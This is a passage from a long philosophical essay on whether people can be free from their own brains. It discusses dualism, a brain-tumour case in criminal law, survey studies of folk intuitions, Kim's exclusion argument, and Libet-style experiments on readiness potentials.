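Premise 1 is slightly too strong. A cramp in Mara's leg can stop her from walking, though the leg is part of her, and a small region of her brain could hinder her in the same way. The premise does hold for the whole of whatever makes her decisions. The argument therefore allows freedom from a tic or a lesion, but if people are wholly physical, it rules out freedom from the entire brain.

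Scientists who reject the soul still sometimes write as if they believed in it. In *Me & My Brain*, Mudrik and Maoz found a "double-subject fallacy" in prominent neuroscientific texts, whose writers treat the brain and the person as two subjects who can be in different psychological states. Their example is "my brain knew before I did". This may be true and important if it means that a process in the brain began before the person was aware of it, but that is no reason to think the brain is a separate subject that knew first.

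Daniel Dennett summed up the general mistake in *Elbow Room* (1984): "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything." Suppose Mara says that her fear of damp, not she, voted for the roof. She might then disown her memory of last winter, her belief about the cost and her habit of siding with the treasurer. At each step there is less of her, and one more thing seems to control her from outside. In the end she is a point with no wants, beliefs or memories, and everything controls it. A self like that would have nothing to choose with, so freeing it would be no use to anyone.

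Enlarging the self can be just as convenient. MacCallum describes people who count their family or nation as part of themselves, and so feel a restriction on it as a restriction on them. An addict could make himself free from his craving merely by counting it as his own. Dennett's remark is a good reason not to shrink the self to nothing, but it does not settle what belongs to the self.

### The soul as the one who is free

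A substance dualist can accept the argument and welcome its conclusion. Substance dualism is the view that a person is, or has as an essential part, a non-physical thing that thinks. René Descartes held this view, and wrote that the will is by nature so free that nothing can ever constrain it. In his *Meditations* (1641), he argued that he could clearly conceive of himself existing as a thinking thing without a body, and that God could bring about anything he clearly conceived, so mind and body must be distinct. Antoine Arnauld objected that a person might clearly conceive of a right-angled triangle while doubting Pythagoras's theorem, even though the theorem is true of every such triangle. Our ability to conceive of something without a certain property may only reflect how little we know about it.

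Richard Swinburne, who defends dualism in *Mind, Brain, and Free Will* (2013), relies on a different sort of case. Suppose surgeons move each half of Mara's brain into a new body, and two people wake up with her memories and character. They can't both be Mara, since they are two people. Someone who knew where every atom had gone would still not know which of them, if either, was Mara. Swinburne concludes that there must be a further fact about where her soul went. Derek Parfit instead concluded from such cases that the question has no deeper answer, and that people wrongly assume it must have one. Swinburne's argument will persuade those already sure that there is always a definite fact about who survives.

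The oldest objection to dualism is about how soul and body interact. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul, which takes up no space, could move a body. He replied that people grasp the union of soul and body through ordinary life, not through analysis, and she was not satisfied. A modern dualist can give the better answer that a cause need not push its effect. Physicists, too, have basic laws that state what causes what without explaining how. This greatly weakens the objection, but it is not evidence that souls act on bodies. If Mara's soul makes a difference to her vote, some of her neurons must fire when their physical surroundings were not enough to make them fire, and nobody has observed this.

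Physical closure makes the difficulty worse. If the firing has a sufficient physical cause whenever it has a sufficient cause at all, the soul seems to have nothing left to contribute. The same problem arises for some views on which the mind is not a separate thing. Swinburne rejects closure where people's intentions are concerned. He argues that nobody could have good evidence that intentions cause nothing, because the evidence would include people's reports of their intentions, and we can trust those reports only if the intentions caused them. This is a strong argument against epiphenomenalism, but it has no force against someone who thinks that intentions are brain processes with many effects.

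Even if dualism is true, the will still depends on the brain in some ways. Swinburne accepts that the brain produces many of our desires, and he thinks free choice matters chiefly when a strong desire conflicts with what a person believes she ought to do. Mara's soul would still need her brain to hear the chair and lift her arm. So the dualist wants only a will whose choices the brain doesn't settle. But if the soul's own nature settled them instead, Mara's choices would still be necessitated.

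Kant, writing about knowledge, imagined a dove that feels the air resist its wings and supposes it would fly better in empty space. The brain, like the air, can be an obstacle, as when a stroke paralyses Mara's arm or a seizure jerks it upwards. But it is also the means by which she compares the cost of the roof with the cost of damp, decides, and lifts her hand. Nahmias begins *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting* with someone choosing between two job offers. On a physicalist view, taking away that person's brain activity would leave nobody to consider the offers, so it could not make the chooser freer.

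### A tumour and an excuse

Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a cause obstructs a person's will or is a means by which it acts. Around 2000 a forty-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia with no record of sexual interest in children began to collect pornography, some of it involving children, and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him of child molestation. He went to hospital complaining of a headache, where he propositioned the nurses, said he was afraid he would rape his landlady, and seemed unconcerned that he had urinated on himself. A scan showed a tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes that is important for restraining impulses. Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published his case in 2003, and *From Neuroscience to Law* gives a detailed account.

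After surgeons removed the tumour, the man completed a Sexaholics Anonymous programme and went home. About a year later his headache returned, he began secretly collecting pornography again, and a scan showed that the tumour had regrown. A second operation relieved the symptoms once more.

The timing is good evidence that the tumour contributed, because the behaviour came and went with it twice. How it contributed is less certain. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* attributes the behaviour to a loss of impulse control that may have exposed an orientation he already had. In *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, Joyal (2023) collected 64 cases in which such behaviour followed brain disease or damage, and thinks they reflect general impulsivity or hypersexuality more than a change in whom the patients were attracted to. Patrick Kelly, then chairman of neurosurgery at the New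 York University Medical Center, told CBS News that he had never seen a tumour turn anyone into a paedophile. The expert guidelines in *Acquired Pedophilia* note that the lesions in known cases are scattered across the brain, though perhaps within one connected network, and that the mechanism is unknown.

Eagleman argues in *The Brain on Trial* that the patient's case shows how much everyone's drives depend on the details of their neural machinery, so he thinks the common assumption that people freely choose whether to act on those drives has limits. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Law & Neuroscience* (2015) raises the difficulty that all behaviour presumably has causes in the brain, so the tumour may be only a more tangible explanation of the man's conduct, not an excuse for it.

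Morse accepts that brain processes cause all behaviour. In *Brain Overclaim Syndrome and Criminal Responsibility* (2006), he calls it the "fundamental psycholegal error" to think that a cause excuses merely by being a cause. If it did, it would excuse everyone, and we could not explain why courts excuse a sleepwalker but not a burglar. An abnormal cause is not enough to excuse someone either. In *Irrational Neurolaw Exuberance* (2011), Morse imagines a man whose paranoia makes him scan his surroundings constantly. One day he spots a real attacker whom nobody else would have noticed, and defends himself with reasonable force. His illness helped to cause what he did, yet he needs no excuse, because he was right. If he had attacked a harmless stranger because of a delusion, he might well be excused, but because he was irrational, not because something in his brain caused the attack.

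On Morse's approach, we should ask how the tumour affected the schoolteacher's capacity to reason and control himself. The evidence is mixed. He knew that what he was doing was wrong and tried to hide it, which suggests that he could still respond to the risk of discovery. But in hospital he hid nothing, which suggests that his control was failing badly by then. His healthy brain had also produced his earlier restraint, so if being a product of the brain were enough to make his advances not his own, that restraint would not have been his own either.

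Morse's argument works only for people who already believe that some wrongdoers are responsible. A free will sceptic can agree that causation would excuse everyone if it excused anyone, and conclude that it does excuse everyone. Morse admits this. He calls the sceptic's position an external critique of criminal responsibility, respectable but impossible to prove, and he believes that compatibilism makes better sense of how people hold one another responsible. He thinks the real threat to that practice would be a discovery that people's mental states play no part in causing what they do.

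### What ordinary people think freedom excludes

Many people believe in souls, but few seem to think that free will depends on having one. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson report a survey of 330 people chosen to match the population of the United States. In the survey, 82 per cent agreed that each person has a non-physical essence that makes them unique. Only 30 per cent agreed that people would lack free will if they turned out to have no immaterial souls, while about a third were neutral. In a study by Mele that they also cite, 73 per cent said people could have free will in a story in which scientists prove that everything is physical and minds are just brains. But 79 per cent denied free will to people under the influence of a drug that made them comply, so respondents did not grant it in every story.

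In *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) tested a more direct challenge from neuroscience. Participants read about Jill, who wears a brain scanner for a month. From her brain activity, neuroscientists correctly predict every decision she makes before she is aware of making it, including her vote for governor. If she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, they predict that too. Nahmias and Thompson give figures for 122 students who passed checks for attention and understanding. Of these, 91 per cent agreed that Jill voted of her own free will, and 90 per cent that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12 per cent thought that people would lack free will if such a scanner existed, though two-thirds agreed that it would show that particular brain states cause each decision.

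Participants' answers changed when the neuroscientists could also alter Jill's brain activity. When the neuroscientists had altered a vote, 80 per cent of 166 participants said that she lacked free will. Even for votes the neuroscientists left alone, the share who thought she had free will fell from 91 to 74 per cent. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found much the same pattern in two further experiments, which made the physical basis of her decisions more obvious or replaced the scanner with mind-readers.

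Yet fewer than one in five had called agents free in the earlier stories where neural events fully caused their decisions. Nahmias explains the contrast by bypassing, which occurs when an action is caused without involving the agent's own beliefs, desires and decisions. Readers of a story that mentions only neurons and chemicals are left to suppose that the agent's reasons had no effect, whereas readers of Jill's story can suppose that the scanner detects her reasons at work. Only 21 per cent of the students thought that her reasons had no effect on what she did, and those who saw bypassing tended to deny free will.

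Bypassing may also explain the best-known evidence that ordinary people are incompatibilists. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked people about a deterministic Universe A. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 86 per cent of those asked in the abstract said that nobody in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, which is the incompatibilist answer. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Seventy-two per cent of them held him fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe thought that the horror of the crime had distorted people's judgement. Later researchers confirmed in several cultures that people blame more readily in concrete cases, but the difference does not seem to come from emotion.

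Nahmias and Dylan Murray proposed that the abstract question misleads people into thinking that Bill's neighbours would act the same way whatever they believed or wanted, which is fatalism, not determinism. They argued that a concrete story prevents this mistake because it shows Bill acting on a motive. But Nichols and David Rose analysed people's answers statistically and found that they better fit the opposite order, in which people first decide that determinism rules out free will and then infer that the agents' decisions make no difference.

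Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people call Jill free only because they do not really accept that the prediction is perfect. They gave 102 participants the original stories and asked what else Jill could have done. In a later experiment with 119 participants, she merely pressed a button with her left hand instead of her right. Almost everyone again said that she acted freely when the scientists only predicted her action, and almost everyone denied it when the scientists manipulated her. The table shows how many of the people who gave these majority answers said "yes" to each question.

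| Question about Jill | Vote, predicted | Vote, manipulated | Button, predicted | Button, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could she have acted otherwise after the brain activity occurred? | 69% | 12% | 24% | 29% |
| Could she have acted otherwise once she became aware of what she was going to do? | 81% | 26% | 51% | 22% |
| Could she have changed her mind at that point? | 84% | 21% | 62% | 28% |

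Most of those who thought Jill voted freely seem to have changed the story, since she could hardly defeat a prediction that is never wrong. But when participants said she could have voted differently, some may have meant only that she would have done so if she had wanted to, which a compatibilist can accept. Rose and colleagues tried to rule out this reading in another experiment by asking whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the other hand. On a seven-point scale of agreement, the average was 5.2 when the scientists only predicted her choice and 3.1 when they manipulated it. This result is harder to explain by saying that participants meant "if she had wanted to". The button-pressing results are weaker evidence that participants changed the story, because only 24 per cent of those who called Jill free thought she could have used the other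 hand after the brain activity had occurred. Most of them apparently accepted the prediction, at least on that question, and still thought she was free.

In a final experiment, Rose and colleagues asked participants to imagine that the universe starts again just before Jill decides. When the scientists only predicted her choice, 69 per cent of participants put the chance that she would use the other hand above zero but below 100 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when the scientists interfered. Neither answer contradicts the story, which leaves open whether the universe before her decision fixes what her brain will do. Still, the results suggest that many people assume an open future unless told otherwise.

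Telling them may not be enough. In work from 2020 summarised by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that only 47 per cent of participants who read a concrete deterministic story accepted that the agent could not have acted otherwise. In abstract cases the figure was 32 per cent. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports mostly incompatibilist judgements from studies in which researchers drew participants' attention to how agents' ability to do otherwise differs between deterministic and indeterministic worlds. These findings weaken the case that ordinary people are comfortable with determinism, but they are not evidence that people want to be free from their brains. Someone can accept that Mara decides with her brain and still insist that, a moment earlier, her vote was not yet settled.

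## Does the mind cause anything if the brain causes everything?

Morse thought that responsibility would be in real danger if people's mental states turned out to play no part in causing their actions. Physical causation can seem to show that they play none. If the activity in Mara's brain was enough to raise her hand, her decision to vote for mending the roof seems to have contributed nothing.

### Huxley's steam whistle

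Epiphenomenalism is the view that conscious mental states are effects of brain processes and cause nothing themselves. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley accepted this view in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). He compared the consciousness of animals to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine but has no influence on it. He thought the same was true of people, and that what we call volition does not cause voluntary acts. He described it as only "the symbol of that state of the brain which is the immediate cause".

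Huxley's evidence came from injured people and animals. A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing in his feet, but if someone tickles his soles, his legs draw up. Huxley inferred that the cord below the cut is not conscious, in people or in frogs. Yet if an experimenter puts acid on the side of a frog whose cord has been cut, the frog wipes it off with the nearer foot, and if someone holds that leg, the frog uses the other. A frog without the front part of its brain will starve rather than feed itself. But if it sits on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs carefully onto the back of the hand.

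Huxley's most striking case was a French sergeant with a bullet wound to the head. Every few weeks, for about a day, the man fell into a state in which pins and electric shocks had no visible effect and he drank vinegar as readily as water. In this state he once wrote to his general, recommending himself for a medal. As he wrote, someone pulled away one sheet after another, so that the last held only his signature. He then went over this almost blank page, moving his lips, and made corrections in the places that matched his words on the missing sheets. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man was unconscious.

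Even if the sergeant was unconscious, such cases show only that complicated, purposeful movements can happen without consciousness. They don't show that consciousness never causes movements, just as fires that start without an arsonist don't show that arsonists never start fires. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, makes a similar reply to Wegner, whom many consider a modern epiphenomenalist, though Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, thinks they misread him. The frogs and the sergeant had also lost some abilities. The frogs no longer looked for food, and the sergeant stumbled into things in unfamiliar places. The lack of consciousness might explain this, but Huxley could attribute it to the brain damage, and cases that involve both can't settle which of them mattered.

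Huxley still thought that people have free will, because they can often do as they like. He thought a greyhound chasing a hare is free, unlike one on a leash, because nothing prevents it from doing what it desires. Hobbes had a similar view of freedom, but in Huxley's account the greyhound's desire does not cause the chase. Light from the hare acts on the greyhound's brain, which causes both the desire and the chase. Davidson held that people act for a reason only if the reason causes the action. If he and Huxley are both right, neither the greyhound nor Mara ever acts for a reason. Mara's vote would match her wish for a dry building, but the wish would not cause it. It is hard to see how that match alone could make the vote up to her.

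### Kim's exclusion argument

Huxley relied on the lack of evidence that consciousness moves anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim later developed a more general argument, which needs no frogs. Suppose that chance played no part between Mara's decision and the movement of her hand. A simple version then runs:

1. Mara's decision is distinct from every physical event, including the brain activity it depends on.
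2. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time. So some physical event, presumably in Mara's brain, was enough to raise her hand.
3. If an event has a sufficient physical cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, except in rare coincidences.
4. So Mara's decision did not cause her hand to rise.

The same reasoning applies to any other mental event, so if the premises are true, mental events have no physical effects.

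Premise 2 is physical closure with a time added, as in Kim's own version, which *Explaining Causal Closure* follows. Specifying the time rules out Lowe's dualist, for whom the sufficient physical cause comes before the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes the usual evidence for closure. Physicists have found the causes of a great many kinds of physical event without ever needing a separate mental cause, and physiologists can argue in the same way about the body. This is a reasonable inference from past success, though nobody has traced every nerve impulse behind a vote.

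Premise 3 allows for cases such as two assassins who happen to shoot the same man at the same moment. It would be an incredible coincidence if every human action had two independent causes like this, each sufficient. However, most physicalists think that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Mara's decision and her brain activity would then not be independent, so it would be no coincidence that they occur together. Kim thought it was still hard to see how the decision could cause anything, because the brain activity it depends on would already be enough to cause her action.

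According to *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kim's argument assumes that the mind has effects and derives a contradiction. He took this as a reason to give up the idea that mental properties can't be reduced to physical ones, not to conclude that decisions have no effects.

Identity theorists avoid the conclusion by denying premise 1. Dualists who believe the mind acts on the body usually deny premise 2, and nonreductive physicalists usually deny premise 3. Epiphenomenalists accept all three premises and the conclusion.

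### Is the decision a brain event?

According to the identity theory, Mara's decision is a brain event. If that is right, the decision and the brain event are the same cause of the vote, just as a club's treasurer and its oldest member can be the same person signing a cheque.

The usual objection is that creatures with very different brains can be in the same mental state. An octopus can presumably feel pain, though its nervous system is quite unlike ours, so pain cannot be one kind of human brain activity. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and it probably applies within a single person too, since Mara's neurons are unlikely to fire in exactly the same pattern twice. Kim and others answered that pain in humans and pain in octopuses are different properties with the same name. The drawback of this answer is that humans and octopuses then share no single state of pain.

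Davidson made a weaker identity claim, that each particular decision is a particular physical event, although deciding in general is not any one kind of physical event. Multiple realisability doesn't threaten this view, but his critics found another problem. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the sound has both a pitch and a meaning, but only the pitch makes a difference to whether the glass breaks. The critics asked why the content of Mara's decision should make any more difference to whether her arm moves. Davidson replied that events cause what they do however we describe them. This doesn't remove the worry, because the same is true of the soprano's note, and its meaning still plays no part in shattering the glass.

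Kim eventually held that mental properties can be reduced to physical ones, except for the intrinsic felt qualities of experience. On this view, Mara's decision could cause her vote, but by his own argument the felt quality of a toothache would cause nothing.

### Could the mind act on the body from outside?

Dualists who deny premise 2 believe that some movements need a non-physical cause. One old objection is that a soul would have to add energy to the brain to make a neuron fire, which would break conservation of energy, the law that total energy stays the same. In 1925 C. D. Broad suggested that a soul might only redistribute energy already there, so conservation of energy does not clearly rule out souls that act on brains. A better objection is that nobody has found a movement that needs a non-physical cause.

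Lynne Rudder Baker, who was not a Cartesian dualist, gave a different reason to doubt closure. She argued that explaining actions by people's beliefs and wants is so well established, in science and in daily life, that we should reject closure if it conflicts with this practice. But closure conflicts with it only when combined with premises 1 and 3, so she would need to show that closure is the least secure of the three.

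### Changing the decision and changing the neurons

Nonreductive physicalists hold that mental properties are not identical to physical properties but depend on them completely. They say that neural activity *realises* Mara's decision, as a particular arrangement of moving molecules realises the boiling of water in a flask. Most deny premise 3 because a thing and what realises it are not separate causes, as the assassins are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a man who steps on a woman's toe. Both the man and his foot cause her pain, and neither prevents the other from being a cause.

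James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation gives a more precise reason to reject premise 3. On this theory, roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention that changed the first would change the second. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn a similar idea into two conditions, which they apply to situations relevantly like the actual one. One event causes another if

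1. whenever the first occurs, so does the second, and
2. whenever the first does not occur, neither does the second.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson is enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. So the peck depends on the target's being red, not on the exact shade.

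Suppose Mara's decision to vote for the motion consisted, this time, in a certain pattern of firing in millions of neurons, pattern N. One neuron could easily have fired a thousandth of a second later without changing what she decided. The table compares what happened with two similar situations.

| Situation | Does Mara decide to vote for the motion? | Does exact pattern N occur? | Does her hand rise? |
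|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One neuron fires slightly later | Yes | No | Yes |
| She decides against the motion | No | No | No |

Her hand goes up exactly when she decides to vote for the motion, so the decision meets both conditions. Pattern N meets only the first, because in the second situation it is absent and her hand still goes up. Pattern N was enough to raise her hand, but on this account her decision was the cause. If that is right, premise 3 is false, because the movement had a sufficient physical cause and also a distinct mental one.

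List and Menzies point out that something can be sufficient for an effect without causing it. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill is trivially sufficient for him not to become pregnant, but it has no influence on whether he does.

Woodward took his own example from Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average, so the plan could stay the same while the exact sequence varied.

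The two conditions also explain how Mara's decision differs from the words of the soprano's song. The glass would still have broken if the soprano had sung other words at the same pitch and volume, but Mara's hand would have stayed down if she had decided differently. The conditions also give a plausible result for the woman with the anarchic hand, whose decision to leave the fish bones alone made no difference to what the hand did.

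Decisions do not always pass this test. If her hand trembled slightly as it rose, the exact pattern rather than the decision may explain the tremble, because most ways of realising the same decision would have produced a steadier movement. List and Menzies therefore think that whether mental states cause a given kind of behaviour is an empirical question, which premise 3 cannot settle in advance.

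### Objections to the interventionist reply

Kim answered that causation is more than dependence. A cause must produce its effect, as a moving billiard ball drives another, and he thought that when we ask whether the mind moves the body, we are asking about this kind of causation. List and Menzies reply that he never explains what production is, whereas controlled experiments test for difference-making. Raatikainen (2018) argues in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* that Kim's argument does not fit well with any systematic view of causation. Someone who feels that minds must push will remain unsatisfied. But Mara's hand would have stayed down if she had decided differently, and that matters more than pushing when we judge whether she controlled her vote.

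Another objection is that the table never changes the decision alone. In the third row her brain activity also differs, so perhaps only the neurons affect whether her hand rises, and the decision has no effect. To find out, we should remove the decision and leave everything physical as it was. Her hand would surely still rise. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer answered that this test is too strict, because it would also count against the neurons as a cause. If we keep the decision but have different neurons realise it, her hand still rises.

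A nonreductive physicalist can add that nobody could remove the decision and leave the neurons exactly as they were, any more than one could stop water boiling without changing the motion of its molecules. An engineer, by contrast, could remove Huxley's whistle and the train would run just as well. If Mara's neurons merely caused her decision, as the engine causes the whistle's sound, we could at least imagine removing the decision alone, and her hand would still go up. So the interventionist reply works only if her neural activity realises her decision. The reply gives physicalists a reason not to follow Huxley, but it does not refute someone who already thinks that consciousness is a separate by-product of the brain.

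List and Menzies also conclude that the decision can exclude the exact neural pattern as a cause of the movement. This conclusion depends on the assumption that if pattern N had not occurred, a slightly different pattern would have realised the same decision. They defend the assumption by arguing that people expect genuine causes to keep working when small details change. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that Kim relied on a biased idea of causation, but thinks List and Menzies put too much weight on how sensitive an effect is to the way its cause is realised.

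Their conclusion also covers only very detailed descriptions of the brain. A less detailed description would be that the firing rate in a certain group of Mara's neurons was above a certain level. That could be true in the first two rows of the table and false in the third, in which case it would meet both conditions as well as her decision does. The average firing rates in Andersen's monkeys were neural properties of this sort. So the brain is probably still a cause of her vote under some description. This doesn't threaten her freedom, because her decision needs to be a cause of her vote but doesn't need to be the only cause.

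Finally, counterfactual dependence may be too common to be enough for causation. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that it is enough and that mental events therefore have physical effects, but he acknowledges that the same principle implies some other higher-level causes that people may find problematic. Beebee is confident that some defence of this kind will succeed, and thinks Woodward's is the most likely to.

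### Talking about what we feel

Epiphenomenalists don't need to answer any of this, since they accept Kim's conclusion. But they have to explain how people talk about their conscious states. Suppose Mara says, "I felt nervous when I put my hand up." Her lips and tongue are physical, so on the epiphenomenalist view her nervousness didn't affect what she said. She would have said the same words if she had felt nothing. On this view, Huxley's consciousness didn't affect what he wrote about consciousness either.

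This is strange, and it may also undermine the view. Swinburne's argument about reports of intentions applies to reports of feelings too. If feelings never cause anyone to say or write anything about them, it is unclear why such reports are evidence that feelings exist.

The standard answer is that a report can be reliable even if what it reports didn't cause it. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming because low pressure causes both, even though the storm doesn't make the barometer fall. Similarly, one state of Mara's brain may cause both her nervousness and her remark about it. The eighteenth-century naturalist Charles Bonnet, whom Huxley quotes, imagined an automaton that could speak in this way. Its brain connects the sounds it hears to the movements of its voice so well that its words amount to judgements and reasoning. Bonnet wrote that the automaton would be a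 man if it were given a soul that only watches the movements but believes it causes them.

This answer removes the contradiction, but not all of the difficulty. We trust barometers because people have compared them with the weather. Mara would have to compare her reports with her feelings herself, and if she told anyone the result, her feelings would have had no influence on that statement either. An epiphenomenalist can say that Mara knows her feelings directly, by having them, and not by inferring them from what she says. That may be true, but epiphenomenalism still implies that nothing anyone has said or written in defence of consciousness happened because anyone was conscious. The argument from talk does not prove epiphenomenalism false, but it is a good reason to prefer a view on which Mara's feeling is part of what makes her speak.

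### From "my brain caused it" to "I didn't"

The neuroscientist Sam Harris writes that his choice of coffee over tea was "made for me by events in my brain". List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, argue that remarks like this depend on an unstated exclusion argument. Even if Mara's brain caused her hand to rise, it doesn't follow that her decision did not. That conclusion requires two further premises, that the decision is distinct from the brain activity and that the two cannot both be causes. Identity theorists reject the first premise, and nonreductive physicalists reject the second. Brain scans cannot establish either premise, since all sides expect to find neural activity that is enough to move her hand.

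Replacing sufficient causes with causes that only make the movement very likely doesn't help a sceptic either. List and Menzies show that the exclusion argument can be restated this way, but the restated version still needs the premise that the brain's contribution rules out the mind's.

None of this proves that Mara was free. Her decision may have caused her vote even if the past and the laws of nature fixed that decision, and incompatibilists will say she lacked free will in that case. Experiments could still show that her decision played no part. They would have to show that the brain activity that moved her hand was separate from the activity that realised her decision, so that her hand would have gone up whatever she decided.

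## When the brain starts an action and when we become aware of deciding

People who say that the brain decides before we do are usually thinking of an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Researchers had known since the 1960s that electrical activity called the readiness potential builds up slowly at the scalp before people move at a moment they choose. Other brain activity hides this potential in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Libet wanted to know whether the potential begins before or after people become aware of wanting to move.

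### Libet's experiment

Participants watched a spot of light travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They had to wait for one full turn and then, whenever they felt like it, flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand. Libet told some of them "to let the urge to act appear on its own at any time", without planning when to move. Afterwards they said where the spot had been at a certain moment. Triggiani and colleagues list the moments that Libet asked about in different sets of trials:

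- W, for "willing": when participants first became aware of wanting to move.
- M: when they became aware that they were actually moving.
- S: when they felt a faint pulse on the back of the hand. They did not move in these trials, and the pulse came at random times.

Libet knew exactly when each pulse came, so he could use the S reports to check how accurately participants timed events with the clock. He concluded that they placed events about 50 milliseconds too early.

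Among participants who said they had not planned their movements, the readiness potential began on average 550 milliseconds before the movement. The average W time was 200 milliseconds before it, or 150 after Libet corrected for the error. So the brain activity began about a third of a second before the moment when people said they first wanted to move. Across all the recordings, according to *Volition and the Brain*, the potential began anywhere from 1,200 to 225 milliseconds before the movement, with an average of 635.

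Braun and colleagues combined almost 40 experiments of this kind in 2021 and found the same order of events. On average, W time came 122 milliseconds before the movement. They could compare W time with the start of the brain activity in only six published studies, and in those the activity came first by an average of 479 milliseconds.

### The argument that the brain decides first

Libet wrote that the brain "decides" to start such a movement before the person is aware of any decision, and that in this case "conscious free will is not doing it". *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* quotes both remarks, along with his suggestion that some of his findings "may be applicable to all consciously intended acts". A full argument from his numbers to the conclusion that nobody acts freely would run as follows:

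1. The readiness potential begins about 550 milliseconds before the movement.
2. The start of the potential is the brain's decision to move. (Disputed)
3. Participants become conscious of deciding only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. (Disputed)
4. A cause cannot come after its effect.
5. So a conscious decision did not start these movements.
6. Other voluntary actions start in the same way. (Disputed)
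7. People act freely only if their conscious decisions start their actions. (Disputed)
8. So people never act freely.

Libet did not accept the last step. He thought people could still consciously veto a movement after W, so for him freedom did not depend on consciousness starting the action.

### Predicting choices from brain activity

If the brain decides first, researchers should be able to detect the decision before the person is aware of it. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press a button with either hand whenever they liked. A new letter appeared on a screen every half-second, and participants later said which letter they had seen when they made their choice. On average, they reported choosing about one second before they moved. But patterns of blood flow at the very front of the brain and in part of the parietal cortex, towards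 the back, predicted which hand they would use about seven seconds before the reported choice. Because blood flow lags behind the activity of neurons, the researchers estimated that the predictive activity began up to ten seconds before that choice.

The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A slight early leaning towards one hand could produce this result and still leave the choice open. The leaning may not be part of a decision at all. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska predicted choices of this kind about as well from people's previous choices alone, because people are bad at choosing randomly. Soon's group later predicted whether participants would add or subtract two numbers, four seconds before they said they had decided.

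Itzhak Fried and colleagues got much better accuracy in 2011 by recording from single neurons. Their twelve participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had placed electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. While the patients did Libet's task, many neurons in the frontal cortex gradually changed their firing rates over the 1.5 seconds before W. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region that helps prepare movements, the researchers could predict a decision 700 milliseconds before W with more than 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

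The researchers were distinguishing activity shortly before a decision from activity well before it, whereas Soon's task was to predict which of two things someone would do. They found the relevant stretches of activity by working backwards from W, so their work does not show how often similar activity occurs and then fades without a decision.

### Noise that looks like a decision

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene showed how working backwards could produce a readiness potential even if nothing is decided when it begins. In their stochastic accumulator model, the instruction to move at some point gives the motor system a steady push, which brings its activity close to the threshold for moving but not over it. The activity also fluctuates randomly, and the person moves when a fluctuation happens to carry it across. In each small step of time Δt, the activity *x* changes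 by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is the steady push, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is a random number and *c* is the strength of the noise. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, just below the threshold.

In a simplified version, coin tosses replace the noise. Suppose activity starts at 5 and the threshold is 7. Every tenth of a second, activity falls by a fifth, and then we toss a coin and add 2 for heads or nothing for tails. At 5, the loss and the average gain are both 1, so activity tends to stay around 5. It crosses the threshold only after a run of heads. The table shows four trials, lined up at the moment of crossing.

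| Time before crossing | 0.5 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Trial 2 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Trial 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Trial 4 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

The average is flat at first and then climbs smoothly from 0.4 seconds before the crossing, though nothing special happened at that point in any of the trials. It climbs because we chose to look only at the moments just before a crossing. In trial 2, activity had also reached 6.8 earlier, 0.8 seconds before the crossing, but then it fell back. A researcher who lined up recordings at the movement would never notice how often that happens.

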